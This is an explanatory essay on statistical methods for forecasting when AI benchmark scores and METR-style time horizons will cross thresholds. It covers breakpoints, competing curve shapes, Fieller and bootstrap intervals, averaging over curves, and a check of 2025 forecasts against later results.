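A breakpoint is a date at which the slope of a fitted line may change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for one in the Capabilities Index without using the date when reasoning models arrived. It fitted two connected lines to the scores of 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. A program tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet and selected 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

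AIC fell from 48.8 for a single line to 43.6 for a broken line, an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break. BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the broken line had the lower AIC in 90 percent of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80 percent.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. With the noise variance counted as a parameter, the small-sample correction for 17 points would cut the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 2. The comparison also counts the break date as one parameter, which understates how much freedom a search over thousands of dates gives the broken line to fit noise. Epoch AI compared the broken line only with a straight line, not with a smooth curve, so a gradual acceleration could have produced the same result. Its 90 percent interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

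The date is also puzzling because, taken at face value, the faster pace began too early for reasoning models to have caused it. The 90 percent interval for the break ends on 19 August 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September.

The April date may result from requiring the two lines to meet. If progress jumped in September 2024 and then became faster, the later line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one before September. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5, a jump of 3 points would move the crossing about five months earlier, to April. Epoch AI's later study, which didn't require the lines to meet, found both a jump and a steeper slope. The April date therefore doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, but a forecaster shouldn't treat April as the month when progress changed.

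A break also leaves fewer scores to fit. If a forecaster allows one at the middle of the seven invented scores and fits a line to the last four, the line reaches 60 percent in 19 months instead of 23. Its slope is based on more recent scores but is less precise. The line's leverage two years after the last score is 6.3, compared with 1.9 for the line through all seven, so noise in the scores produces more than three times the variance in the forecast.

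### The dispute over METR's series

The argument about which curve suits AI progress has centred on METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues defended a straight line on the logarithmic scale in an appendix to their paper. They had only 12 frontier models, and the line, with two parameters, reached an R² of at least 0.96. They found that a straight line in raw hours and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. They also considered a double exponential,

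log(horizon) = a + b·exp(c(date + d))

For small values of c, this curve is almost the same as the simple exponential, so it can always fit at least as well, and with 12 models the extra parameters would probably fit noise. They set aside an S-shaped curve for a similar reason. Its early part looks exponential, and if there is no sign of levelling off, we can't tell from the data when a plateau will come or how high it will be.

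This is a sound argument against adding parameters, but a weaker one for continuing a single line through all the years, since any series that rises throughout can easily reach a high R². There were already signs that the pace had changed. The newest model, o3, lay above the long-run line by more than noise would readily explain (p = 0.006). The 2024 models alone implied a doubling time of about three months, although Kwa and colleagues thought there were too few of them for a robust extrapolation. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, compared with the 2.5-fold growth expected from the original doubling time of 207 days.

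#### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data support a slowdown equally well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025:

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

The curve's turning point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, which was already in the past. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, had seen no sign of levelling off.

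The result depends a good deal on the scale. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the raw horizons, whereas METR used logarithms. On the raw scale, the models of 2019 to 2023 barely affect the fit because their horizons run from seconds to a few minutes. A curve could be wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of 20 with an error of less than a minute. In effect, Ge and colleagues fitted three parameters to the most recent models, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line when measured in minutes.

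An S-shaped curve of this form reaches half its final height at the turning point, which makes the claim testable. In the METR results that Epoch AI reproduces, Grok 4, released a month after the turning point, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the curve's ceiling must be near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR first estimated its horizon at 289 minutes. The interval around that estimate included 200 minutes, so this result alone didn't refute the curve.

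Claude Opus 4.6 made the ceiling untenable, because METR's estimate of its horizon, 11 hours 59 minutes, is about 3.6 times as high. Some of the difference could come from the change of test suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Some could also come from the public tasks, since excluding them lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. After both corrections, the horizon would be more than four and a half hours, still above the ceiling.

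Ge and colleagues also proposed a richer model, which separates a language model's basic ability from its reasoning. Each follows an S-shaped curve, and reasoning multiplies basic ability. They estimated the turning points at 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. By then, METR's old suite could not reliably measure the longest horizons, so its results can't show whether growth slowed when the model projected it would.

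In the theory behind their richer model, Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-shaped curves first grows exponentially and then approaches a plateau. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of each S-shaped curve always falls, and so does the slope of their product, which is the sum of those slopes. METR's series, however, became steeper after 2024. The version they fitted to the data can become steeper because it assumes that reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning models appear. The speed-up therefore comes from a new technology that the model takes as given, and the next speed-up would also have to come from one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that whether to expect another breakthrough is a question for people who know the field.

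They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, supports the narrower claim that the forecasts are fragile. It found that linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends fit equally well.

#### Errors measured on two scales

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their single S-shaped curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR chose its curve to minimise errors in logarithms, so METR's curve was bound to do worse in minutes than an exponential fitted for that purpose.

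The same mismatch had already undone an argument for much faster growth. In 2025, after the release of GPT-5, a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons:

H = C/(t_S − t)^q

The horizon H becomes infinite at t_S, and q sets how abruptly this happens. With q equal to 2, the fitted t_S was in May 2026. The post reported a much smaller squared error for the hyperbola than for an exponential, and gave this as a reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

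Another member read the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared their errors in raw units. The hyperbola's total error was 0.21 and the exponential's 1.29. When the member fitted the exponential to the raw horizons as well, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted much better on the logarithmic scale. The author accepted the correction and added a note that the idea had no empirical confirmation so far.

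The mistake was easy to find because the author had published the data and code. It is also easy to repeat, because many programs fit an exponential by taking logarithms first without making this obvious. Using AIC doesn't prevent the mistake, since S in its formula has to be on the same scale for every curve. A safe way to compare the curves is to fit them all and measure all their errors on one scale, then do the same on the other. If the ranking changes with the scale, the data don't show which curve is better.

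#### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The more durable argument for faster growth is conceptual and doesn't depend on how well a curve fits past scores. Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation ARC, argued that forecasters should put at most about 5 percent of their confidence in a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's data. A member of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario AI 2027, replied that he mostly agreed about the data, but his group gave weight to such growth for conceptual reasons.

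One of these reasons is that each tenfold increase in the horizon may be easier than the last. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may require an AI system to learn many general skills, such as planning and noticing errors, but a system that can already work productively for a million years would seem to need hardly any new skill to continue for ten million. Steady progress in skill would then make the horizon grow faster and faster.

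Hilton doubts that any set of skills works for projects of every length. Combining the results of ten intricate million-year projects into one, for example, may be harder than any of the ten. He also gives a reason to expect plain exponential growth in the horizon if computing power grows exponentially. Training on tasks twice as long should take about twice as much computing power, because feedback arrives half as often.

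Another conceptual argument is that a system better than people at everything should be able to complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. Hilton replies that no real system is perfectly reliable. If a system succeeds at 99 percent of million-year tasks and its failures are independent, it completes a chain of 69 such tasks only about half the time. Its 50 percent horizon for such chains is therefore about 69 million years, which is enormous but finite. The AI Futures member called this the main argument against an infinite horizon and said that he remained unsure.

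Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, the argument doesn't show when the acceleration would begin. It could begin at a horizon of one day or of a thousand years, and a forecaster interested in a one-month threshold needs to know which. The argument from general skills has the same limitation, since its most persuasive examples involve tasks far longer than any threshold in use.

Hilton attributes the faster pace after 2024 to reinforcement learning. Developers could increase its computing power very quickly at first because they had started from so little, and he expected growth to slow once its cost approached that of older methods. The fast pace has lasted longer than a brief catch-up would suggest, but it hasn't clearly kept accelerating. The doubling time was about three months among the models of 2024, about three and a half in the nine months after METR's paper, and four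 on the old suite before the update of November 2026. These figures are rough, but a curve heading for infinity should have produced steadily shorter doubling times.

Hilton later wrote that a careful study confirming a break in one trend in AI's mathematical ability would count substantially against his argument. Noam Brown of OpenAI had estimated how long a skilled person would need for the hardest mathematics problems that AI could solve. That time rose about tenfold a year, from five seconds for school problems to about 100 minutes for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. On that trend, Brown expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem in perhaps 2028, but he says this happened much sooner.

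Such a study would have to account for the fact that people hear about the open problems AI solves but seldom about the ones it tries and fails to solve, whereas a time horizon requires a fixed success rate over a whole set of tasks. One respondent pointed out that Epoch AI's index for mathematics shows no clear sign of faster-than-linear growth, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that the index might not show such a change because it doesn't measure how long the problems take people.

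### A rule of choice

These comparisons don't identify a single correct curve, but they support a fairly simple rule. The forecaster should use the lowest degree that backtests don't clearly reject, which for most AI series is a straight line. The scale should have no ceiling near the threshold, which means logits for a percentage, logarithms for a quantity that multiplies, or an index if no single test lasts long enough. The forecaster should add a break only if an event on a known date could have changed the pace, and only if they can name that event without first looking for a bend in the scores.

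For METR's series, the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 meets that condition, so the forecaster extends only the later line. If the test also changed on that date, that would be a reason to correct the scores before fitting, since a new suite can bend a series by itself. A forecaster who projects continually accelerating growth needs to state a mechanism and the date it takes effect. For example, if AI systems begin to do much of the research that improves them, that might justify a steeper line from then on, but the curvature of earlier scores would not show how much steeper.

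Hilton's advice on how much history to use fits this rule. He suggests fitting an exponential to the last year of data to forecast one year ahead, and to the last five years to forecast five years ahead. A short window follows the current pace, while a long one averages over bursts of progress that may not last. However, a one-year window may contain only a handful of models.

No event separates the early invented scores from the later ones, so the rule gives a single straight line in logits, which reaches 60 percent 14 months after the last score and 80 percent after 33. The straight line in percentages reaches them after 23 and 46 months, and is still a useful check. When both lines were fitted to the first five scores, the percentage line predicted the last two better, with an error of 1.9 points against 3.6 for the logit line. In the expanding-window backtest, the logit line did slightly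 better, with an error of 2.1 points against 2.4. Seven scores are too few to show which scale is better, so the preference for logits is based on how tests work.

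## From fitted curve to crossing date and interval

To find a crossing date, the forecaster sets the fitted curve equal to the threshold c and solves for t. For the straight line through the invented scores, this takes one step:

t* = (c − a₀)/a₁ = (60 − 24.14)/5.21 = 6.88

Each unit of t is six months and the last score is at t = 3, so the line reaches 60 percent 23 months after that score. The quadratic formula gives the crossing for a quadratic, and higher degrees usually need a numerical search. Curves of degree 2 or more can meet the threshold more than once, so the forecaster has to pick the first crossing after the last score. The fitted quadratic, for example, also equals 60 percent about 15 years before the last score.

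| Degree | Months from last score to 60 percent | 95 percent interval | Months from last score to 80 percent | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 18 to 30 | 46 | 39 to 56 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 to 31 | 30 | 21 to 69 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 to no limit | never | 12 to no limit |
| 4 | 12 | 3 to no limit | 19 | 5 to no limit |

The estimated crossing date jumps between earlier and later as the polynomial's degree rises. From degree 3 upward, the intervals have no upper end, so the scores rule out only a very early crossing. Even the finite intervals extend further after the estimated date than before it.

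### Why the interval is lopsided

The date when a fitted line crosses the threshold is a ratio. Its numerator contains the estimated level and its denominator is the estimated slope, so both are uncertain. This calculation is called inverse prediction. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for researchers in psychology and neuroscience, gives it as a standard example of a ratio that people often handle badly.

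Dividing by an uncertain slope makes the interval longer on the late side than on the early side. If the true slope of the invented line were half a point per half-year lower than estimated, the crossing would come 4.4 months later, but if it were half a point higher, the crossing would come only 3.6 months earlier. This asymmetry grows as the slope gets closer to zero, because a nearly flat line takes a very long time to reach the threshold. When the denominator of a ratio follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean or variance. A forecast in the form "mean date plus or minus one standard deviation" therefore has no strict meaning, although it can be a fair approximation when the slope is well away from zero.

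The statistician Fieller found a way around the division. Instead of estimating the date and then asking how wrong it might be, his method takes each possible date in turn and tests whether the scores contradict it. Suppose the true line crosses the threshold at date t. The fitted line at that date should then differ from c only because of noise. With normal, independent errors, the quantity

T = (a₀ + a₁t − c) / (s · √(1/7 + t²/28))

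follows Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The square root is that of the leverage at date t, and s is 1.38 points. The 95 percent interval consists of every date for which T lies between −2.57 and 2.57. Squaring both sides and collecting powers of t gives

(a₁² − q²s²/28)·t² − 2a₁(c − a₀)·t + (c − a₀)² − q²s²/7 ≤ 0

where q is 2.57. With the invented numbers this becomes

26.74t² − 373.9t + 1283.9 ≤ 0

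The left side is zero at t = 6.05 and t = 7.93, which are 18 and 30 months after the last score. On a chart, these are the dates where the horizontal line at 60 percent enters and leaves the confidence band around the fitted line. The band widens with time, so the later date is further from the projected crossing date than the earlier one is. The same test works for higher-degree polynomials, using each curve's own leverage and multiplier, and it produced the other intervals in the table.

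A more common shortcut, the delta method (also called the Taylor method), replaces the ratio with a linear approximation and gives a symmetric interval. It works well for the line at 60 percent, where the interval is 18 to 29 months. For the quadratic at 80 percent, it gives 16 to 43 months, which starts too early and ends more than two years too soon compared with the 21 to 69 months from Fieller's approach.

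All these intervals are for the date when the *curve* crosses the threshold. Replacing the leverage h(t) with 1 + h(t) adds the noise of a single model's score, which widens the range for the line at 60 percent only slightly, to 17–31 months.

### When the interval has no end

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) distinguishes three possible outcomes of Fieller's method. If the denominator differs significantly from zero, the result is an ordinary interval. If it doesn't, the result is either two separate stretches that extend to infinity in opposite directions or the whole number line.

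The slope of the invented line is about 20 standard errors from zero, so the interval for its crossing date is finite. If the noise were eight times as large, or about 11 points per score, the data would no longer rule out a flat or falling line. Fieller's method would then include nearly every date after the last score, as well as dates more than a century ago, when a slowly falling line could have been at 60 percent.

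*On Some Problems of Confidence Region Construction* (2021) argues that an interval in two pieces is not illogical, even though it looks like a mistake. The simplest case is a reciprocal. Suppose the slope could be anything from −1 to 3 points per half-year. The time needed to gain one point, in half-years, is 1 divided by the slope, so it must be either at least 1/3 or at most −1, with no possible values in between. A negative time means that the score was a point higher in the past.

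The quadratic has a similar second piece, which the table leaves out. The test for 60 percent accepts dates 10 to 31 months after the last score, but also dates more than 22 years after it. Some quadratics compatible with the data rise past 60 percent, peak, and fall back through it decades later, so the late dates are crossings of the threshold but not first crossings.

If a method always returns two finite dates, its intervals may contain the true crossing date far less often than their stated confidence level. Franz cites a result by the statisticians Gleser and Hwang that shows this problem for any method that never produces an unbounded interval for a ratio, unless something guarantees that the true ratio stays within limits. The same problem arises when a forecaster publishes a date only if its interval is finite, because the share of intervals containing the true date can be arbitrarily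 low among those selected for publication.

### Crossing dates by bootstrap

Fieller's method needs a formula for the error of the curve at each date. The bootstrap refits the curve repeatedly instead, and it works for almost any curve. A program runs the bootstrap in the following steps.

1. Draw a new data set of the same size at random from the original one, with repeats allowed.
2. Fit the chosen kind of curve to the new data.
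3. Record the first date after the last real score at which the curve reaches the threshold. If it never does, record "never".
4. Repeat these steps, typically 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results with every "never" placed after the latest date, and read off the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Results marked "never" must stay in the list. If 30 of every 100 curves never cross, the median is the date by which 50 of the 100 have crossed. A program that drops the 30 reports the date by which 35 have crossed, which is too early. If more than 2.5 percent of the curves never cross, the 95 percent interval has no upper limit, and the forecaster should report it that way. A falling line also counts as "never", even though solving its equation gives a date in the past, which many programs return without a warning.

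The share of plausible curves that never cross a threshold is also a useful result. For the invented data, the estimated errors of the coefficients give an approximate share. About 1 percent of plausible quadratics never reach a score of 60 percent, and about 2 percent never reach 80. For the cubic, the shares are a little over 40 percent and about half. The cubic's shares mostly reflect how poorly seven scores determine its last coefficient, so they don't measure the chance that AI progress will stall.

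The bootstrap works poorly on very short series. When seven models are drawn from seven with repeats, 44 percent of draws contain fewer than the five different dates a degree-4 curve needs, so the program can't fit it. For the cubic, 8 percent of draws fail. The forecaster can instead keep all seven dates and make new scores by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted line. But residuals are smaller than the true errors, because the line was fitted to the same scores, and the percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in s. For the invented line, the resulting interval would be only about two-thirds as wide as Fieller's, so Fieller's formula is the better choice with so few scores.

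Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published crossing distributions of this kind for three tests of AI agents. They used a straight line to relate a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers, and an S-shaped curve to relate that rating to the benchmark score. They fitted the line only to models that were the best of their time but the S-shaped curve to all models, because they assumed that rating and score are related in the same way for the best models as for the rest. They then computed the date at which the combined curve reached a fixed score in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples.

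| Test and score | Best estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), 90 percent | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 90 percent | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research), expert level | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The first two rows assume strong elicitation, meaning the best publicly known tools and prompts. RE-Bench had no public results of that kind. In all three rows, the interval extends much further after the estimate than before it. It runs from 5 months before to 18 months after for SWE-bench Verified, and from 16 months before to 77 months after for RE-Bench.

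Pimpale and colleagues also projected scores for models in a simple scaffold. They estimated that these models would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, after the end of the interval for strong elicitation. Each bootstrap held the setup fixed, so an interval of almost two years did not account for the choice of setup, which moved the estimate by 22 months.

### What to resample

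A bootstrap captures only the sources of variation that its resampling simulates. Resampling models shows how the crossing date might have differed if developers had released a somewhat different set of models. This accounts for differences in ability between models of the same age and for part of the measurement error. The resulting interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because every model in every draw took the same test.

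Resampling tasks accounts for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. It requires every model's result on every task, which developers seldom publish. The program draws a new set of tasks, recalculates all the scores on it and refits the curve. If many tasks are variations on one idea, the program should draw whole families of tasks, or it will count ten near-copies as ten separate pieces of evidence. Resampling the repeated runs on each task covers only the randomness in a model's attempts.

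Whole companies can also be resampled instead of individual models, which keeps together the runs of strong or weak results that come from shared training methods. But only a few companies compete at the top. With three, there are only ten different combinations to draw, and on average one draw in nine takes all its data from a single company. Resampling companies also cannot represent something that affects all of them at once, such as a chip shortage.

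Kwa and colleagues compared several of these sources of error for the date when METR's time horizon would reach one month. They resampled tasks, runs and models separately, changed the weighting and other settings of the fit, and multiplied the task lengths by random factors to simulate noise in the human times. Each test used 10,000 altered data sets. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. When they used only the 2024 and 2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that version because it used seven models.

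Errors in the slope deserve the most attention. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model would reach a horizon of one month in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon delays that by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time delays it by another 4.8 years.

### Errors that scores share

When errors are correlated, a data set contains less information than its size suggests, and an interval based on its size is too narrow.

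Repeated runs are the clearest case. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often all of a model's runs on the same task had the same outcome, either all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, this should have happened for about 60 percent of the sets of runs in METR's data. It happened for 83 percent. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again for the same reason, so running it again teaches the evaluators little. If n runs have correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

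σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If the correlation between runs is 0.5, for example, eight runs provide less information than two independent ones. An interval calculated from the total number of runs will therefore be too narrow. METR's bootstrap largely avoids this by drawing whole tasks and task families first.

Errors common to all models can shift the crossing date in a way that Fieller's interval doesn't account for. If the tasks in the invented test happened to suit AI models and raised every score by 3 points, the crossing at 60 percent would come three and a half months earlier. That shift is not an error if the policy refers to a score on this very test, but if the score stands for a wider ability, the date is three and a half months too early. Shared errors are also why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any one model.

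Errors that persist from one release to the next also distort the slope. In the earlier example, where neighbouring scores had a correlation of one half, the interval for the line's slope had to be about 1.6 times as wide. Widening the whole confidence band by the same factor changes the range from 18–30 months to roughly 16–34 months.

### Uncertainty outside the fitted curve

A statistical program can estimate the noise in the scores and the uncertainty in the coefficients, but only for an assumed form of curve. Choosing a different form can change both the crossing date and its interval. For the same seven scores, the line fitted on the logit scale crosses 60 percent after 14 months, and Fieller's method gives an interval from 11 months to just over 18. The line fitted to the percentages crosses after 23 months, with an interval from 18 to 30. Each interval excludes the other line's estimate,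 and at most one of the two can be a reliable 95 percent interval.

An interval can also depend on which curve is chosen before the trend is fitted. Nguyen and Fithian recalculated METR's horizons with their flexible difficulty curve. Among six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published 95 percent intervals. Those intervals accounted for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but assumed a particular shape for the success curve.

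The pace of progress may also change. If progress on the invented test became twice as fast right after the last score, the line would reach 60 percent after 12 months, while at half the speed it would take 47 months. Both times fall outside the interval of 18 to 30 months, and the residuals of past scores give no information about either change. Kwa and colleagues wrote that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work. They discussed the causes but did not quantify them. They thought that training models to act as agents would probably accelerate the trend, that limits on computing power would slow it somewhat, and that automated AI research would accelerate it once horizons reached tens of hours. METR's estimates for the best models of 2026 were already close to that level.

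A forecaster can estimate the chance that the pace will change from how often it has changed before. METR's series covers somewhat less than eight years and contains one clear change, around 2024. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is about one in four. One event is very weak evidence for a rate, but most published intervals are calculated as if the chance were zero.

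The last source of uncertainty is the delay between a model's existence and the release date attached to its score. If every invented model had existed four months before its release, a model at 60 percent would exist 19 months after the last release instead of 23, and the width of the interval would stay the same. A changing delay is worse because it alters the slope. If the delay grew steadily from two months for the first model to eight for the last, the models would have been finished over a shorter period than their release dates suggest, and progress would have been faster than the fitted curve shows. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a model at 60 percent would exist 11 months after the last release.

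### Four curves through METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, is the most detailed published test of how much the form of the curve matters. It estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend together from results on individual tasks, whereas METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend. A task's difficulty rises with the time people need to complete it, but also varies randomly between tasks of equal length. A model's ability follows a trend over time, with some scatter. The reanalysis compares versions that differ only in the shape of this trend.

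The author fitted four curves to data ending with GPT-5.2, from December 2025: a linear trend (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic that keeps accelerating, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-shaped curve. The four predicted held-out results about equally well, differing by at most about 6 points on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, but their crossing dates for a 50 percent horizon differed much more. The table gives credible intervals, which have a 95 percent probability of containing the crossing date if the model and its prior assumptions are right.

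| Trend | Horizon of one month, mean date | 95 percent credible interval | Horizon of 125 years, mean date | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
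| S-shaped | almost never crosses | none given | almost never crosses | none given |

For the one-month threshold, the linear and quadratic trends differ by 10 months. For the 125-year threshold, which some forecasters use as a sign that AI can take over programming entirely, they differ by 31 months. The gap grows for higher thresholds, as it did for the invented scores. The S-shaped trend fits the past as well as the others, but it can level off below a threshold and never cross it. The single S-shaped curve of Ge and colleagues, for example, has a ceiling too low to reach a one-month horizon.

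Another fit used a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so it reflects the prior and almost nothing from the data.

A METR researcher objected that the main analysis used only the newer test suite. METR has results going back to GPT-2, and he expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full period best. The author then refitted the four trends to all the data, and the differences in fit shrank further, to at most about 3 points. But the longer series has a visible kink that none of the four smooth trends fit well. The extra data therefore did not show which of the four is right, and the kink suggests that a line with a break should also be considered.

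The crossing date also depends on how the horizon is defined. At 80 percent success, the reanalysis distinguishes a *typical* horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from a *marginal* one, for a task drawn at random from all those of that length. The marginal horizon is about ten times shorter, because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests and pull the average success rate down. Using the marginal horizon instead of the typical one moves the one-month crossing from February 2029 to October 2030 under the linear trend, and from February 2028 to January 2029 under the quadratic.

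The size of this gap is in dispute. The reanalysis estimated a recent model's marginal 80 percent horizon at about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The author agreed that this could explain part of the gap, and warned that all the credible intervals were too narrow because the analysis treated the human times as exact. At the linear version's doubling time of 4.3 months, even a tenfold difference in the horizon shifts the crossing date by only 14 months.

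### Averaging over curves

If several curves fit about equally well, the forecaster can combine their distributions instead of choosing one. Each curve k receives a weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a crossing by date t is then

P(crossing by t) = Σ w_k · P_k(crossing by t)

The chance of never crossing combines in the same way. Forecasters should average the probabilities rather than the dates, because the dates have no average if even one curve never crosses the threshold. An average date can also fall between two groups of likely dates, on a date that is unlikely under every curve.

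The table applies this to the invented scores at the 60 percent threshold. Each curve's probability comes from its distance from the threshold divided by its standard error, as in Fieller's method. This treats confidence levels as probabilities, which is reasonable for someone with no strong prior opinion about the coefficients. Mixture A gives half the weight to the logit line and a quarter each to the percentage line and the quadratic. Mixture B gives half to the percentage line and a quarter to each of the others.

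| Months after last score | Percentage line | Logit line | Quadratic | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | under 1% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 18 | 2% | 96% | 75% | 68% | 44% |
| 24 | 63% | over 99% | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 36 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The median crossing is at about 15.5 months in mixture A and 20 months in mixture B. Both mixtures are wider than the distribution from either straight line because they also include the differences between the curves.

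For short series, critics are right that the weights are mostly judgement. A common formula sets each weight in proportion to exp(−AIC/2). If the straight line and the quadratic were the only candidates for the invented scores, plain AIC would give the quadratic 80 percent of the weight, while the version corrected for small samples would give it 1 percent. The reanalysis has the same problem despite using far more data. It states that "your priors rule here" and works through an example for a reader who believes in accelerating growth and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. For a marginal 80 percent horizon of 125 years, that reader's mean date is April 2031. Giving the linear trend an equal third of the weight would move the mean to about May 2032.

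Using a single curve still involves a judgement about weights, because it gives that curve 100 percent and the others zero. That is a stronger assumption than either mixture requires. Stating the weights also lets readers try others and see which conclusions change. With the invented scores, a crossing within three years is very likely under both mixtures, but the chance of one within 18 months depends on which weights are used, and seven scores are too few to justify choosing one set over the other.

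A mixture can only forecast outcomes that its component curves produce. In the invented example, all three curves rise past 60 percent in nearly every version, so no choice of weights can give a substantial probability of a plateau. A forecaster who thinks a plateau is possible has to add it by hand. Assigning a 10 percent probability to a plateau below the threshold lowers mixture A's probability of a crossing within three years from 99 to 90 percent and leaves the 95 percent interval for the crossing date without an upper end.

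## How published projections have turned out

Later results can show whether a trend holds, which an interval fitted to past scores can't do. Few published forecasts give a curve, a date and a number precisely enough to check, and the ones below are all from 2025 or early 2026.

### Scores forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts on 24 February 2025, according to a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where some of the team worked (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, 2025). They first compared six ways of predicting a model's benchmark score. Two used an S-shaped curve to predict the score directly from the model's training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the model's Chatbot Arena Elo rating or the first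 principal component of its other benchmark scores, a weighted sum that captures most of the variation between models.

Pimpale and colleagues ran an expanding-window backtest on 38 models, split into four groups by release date, using six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

| Measure of ability | From training compute | From release date |
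|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The researchers chose the method that goes from release date through Elo, although it came second, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating and companies had mostly stopped publishing training compute. Going from compute through Elo gave the worst result, so an extra step doesn't always help. The differences between methods are noisy because there were few leading models to predict. Some test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer forecasts.

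Both forecasts used runs of 17 models on tests of software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and cybersecurity (Cybench), in a simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The low-elicitation forecast used only these runs, while the high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62 percent in the best public one.

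| Test | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

The best widely reported score on SWE-bench Verified that January was 80.9 percent, which Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Companies tune their own scaffolds for such results, so the fair comparison is with the 87 percent forecast, which was about 6 points too high. That forecast was made eleven months ahead, and its error was smaller than the backtest's average. A fair test of the low forecast of 54 percent needs the original scaffold and limits, because comparing it with 80.9 would mistake gains from better tools for gains from better models.

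On Cybench, the high forecast was probably too low. Anthropic reported about 76 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, but it counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so the comparison is rough. If the two forecasts did miss in opposite directions, at least one of the S-shaped curves from Elo to score must have been inaccurate, because both forecasts used the same line from release date to Elo.

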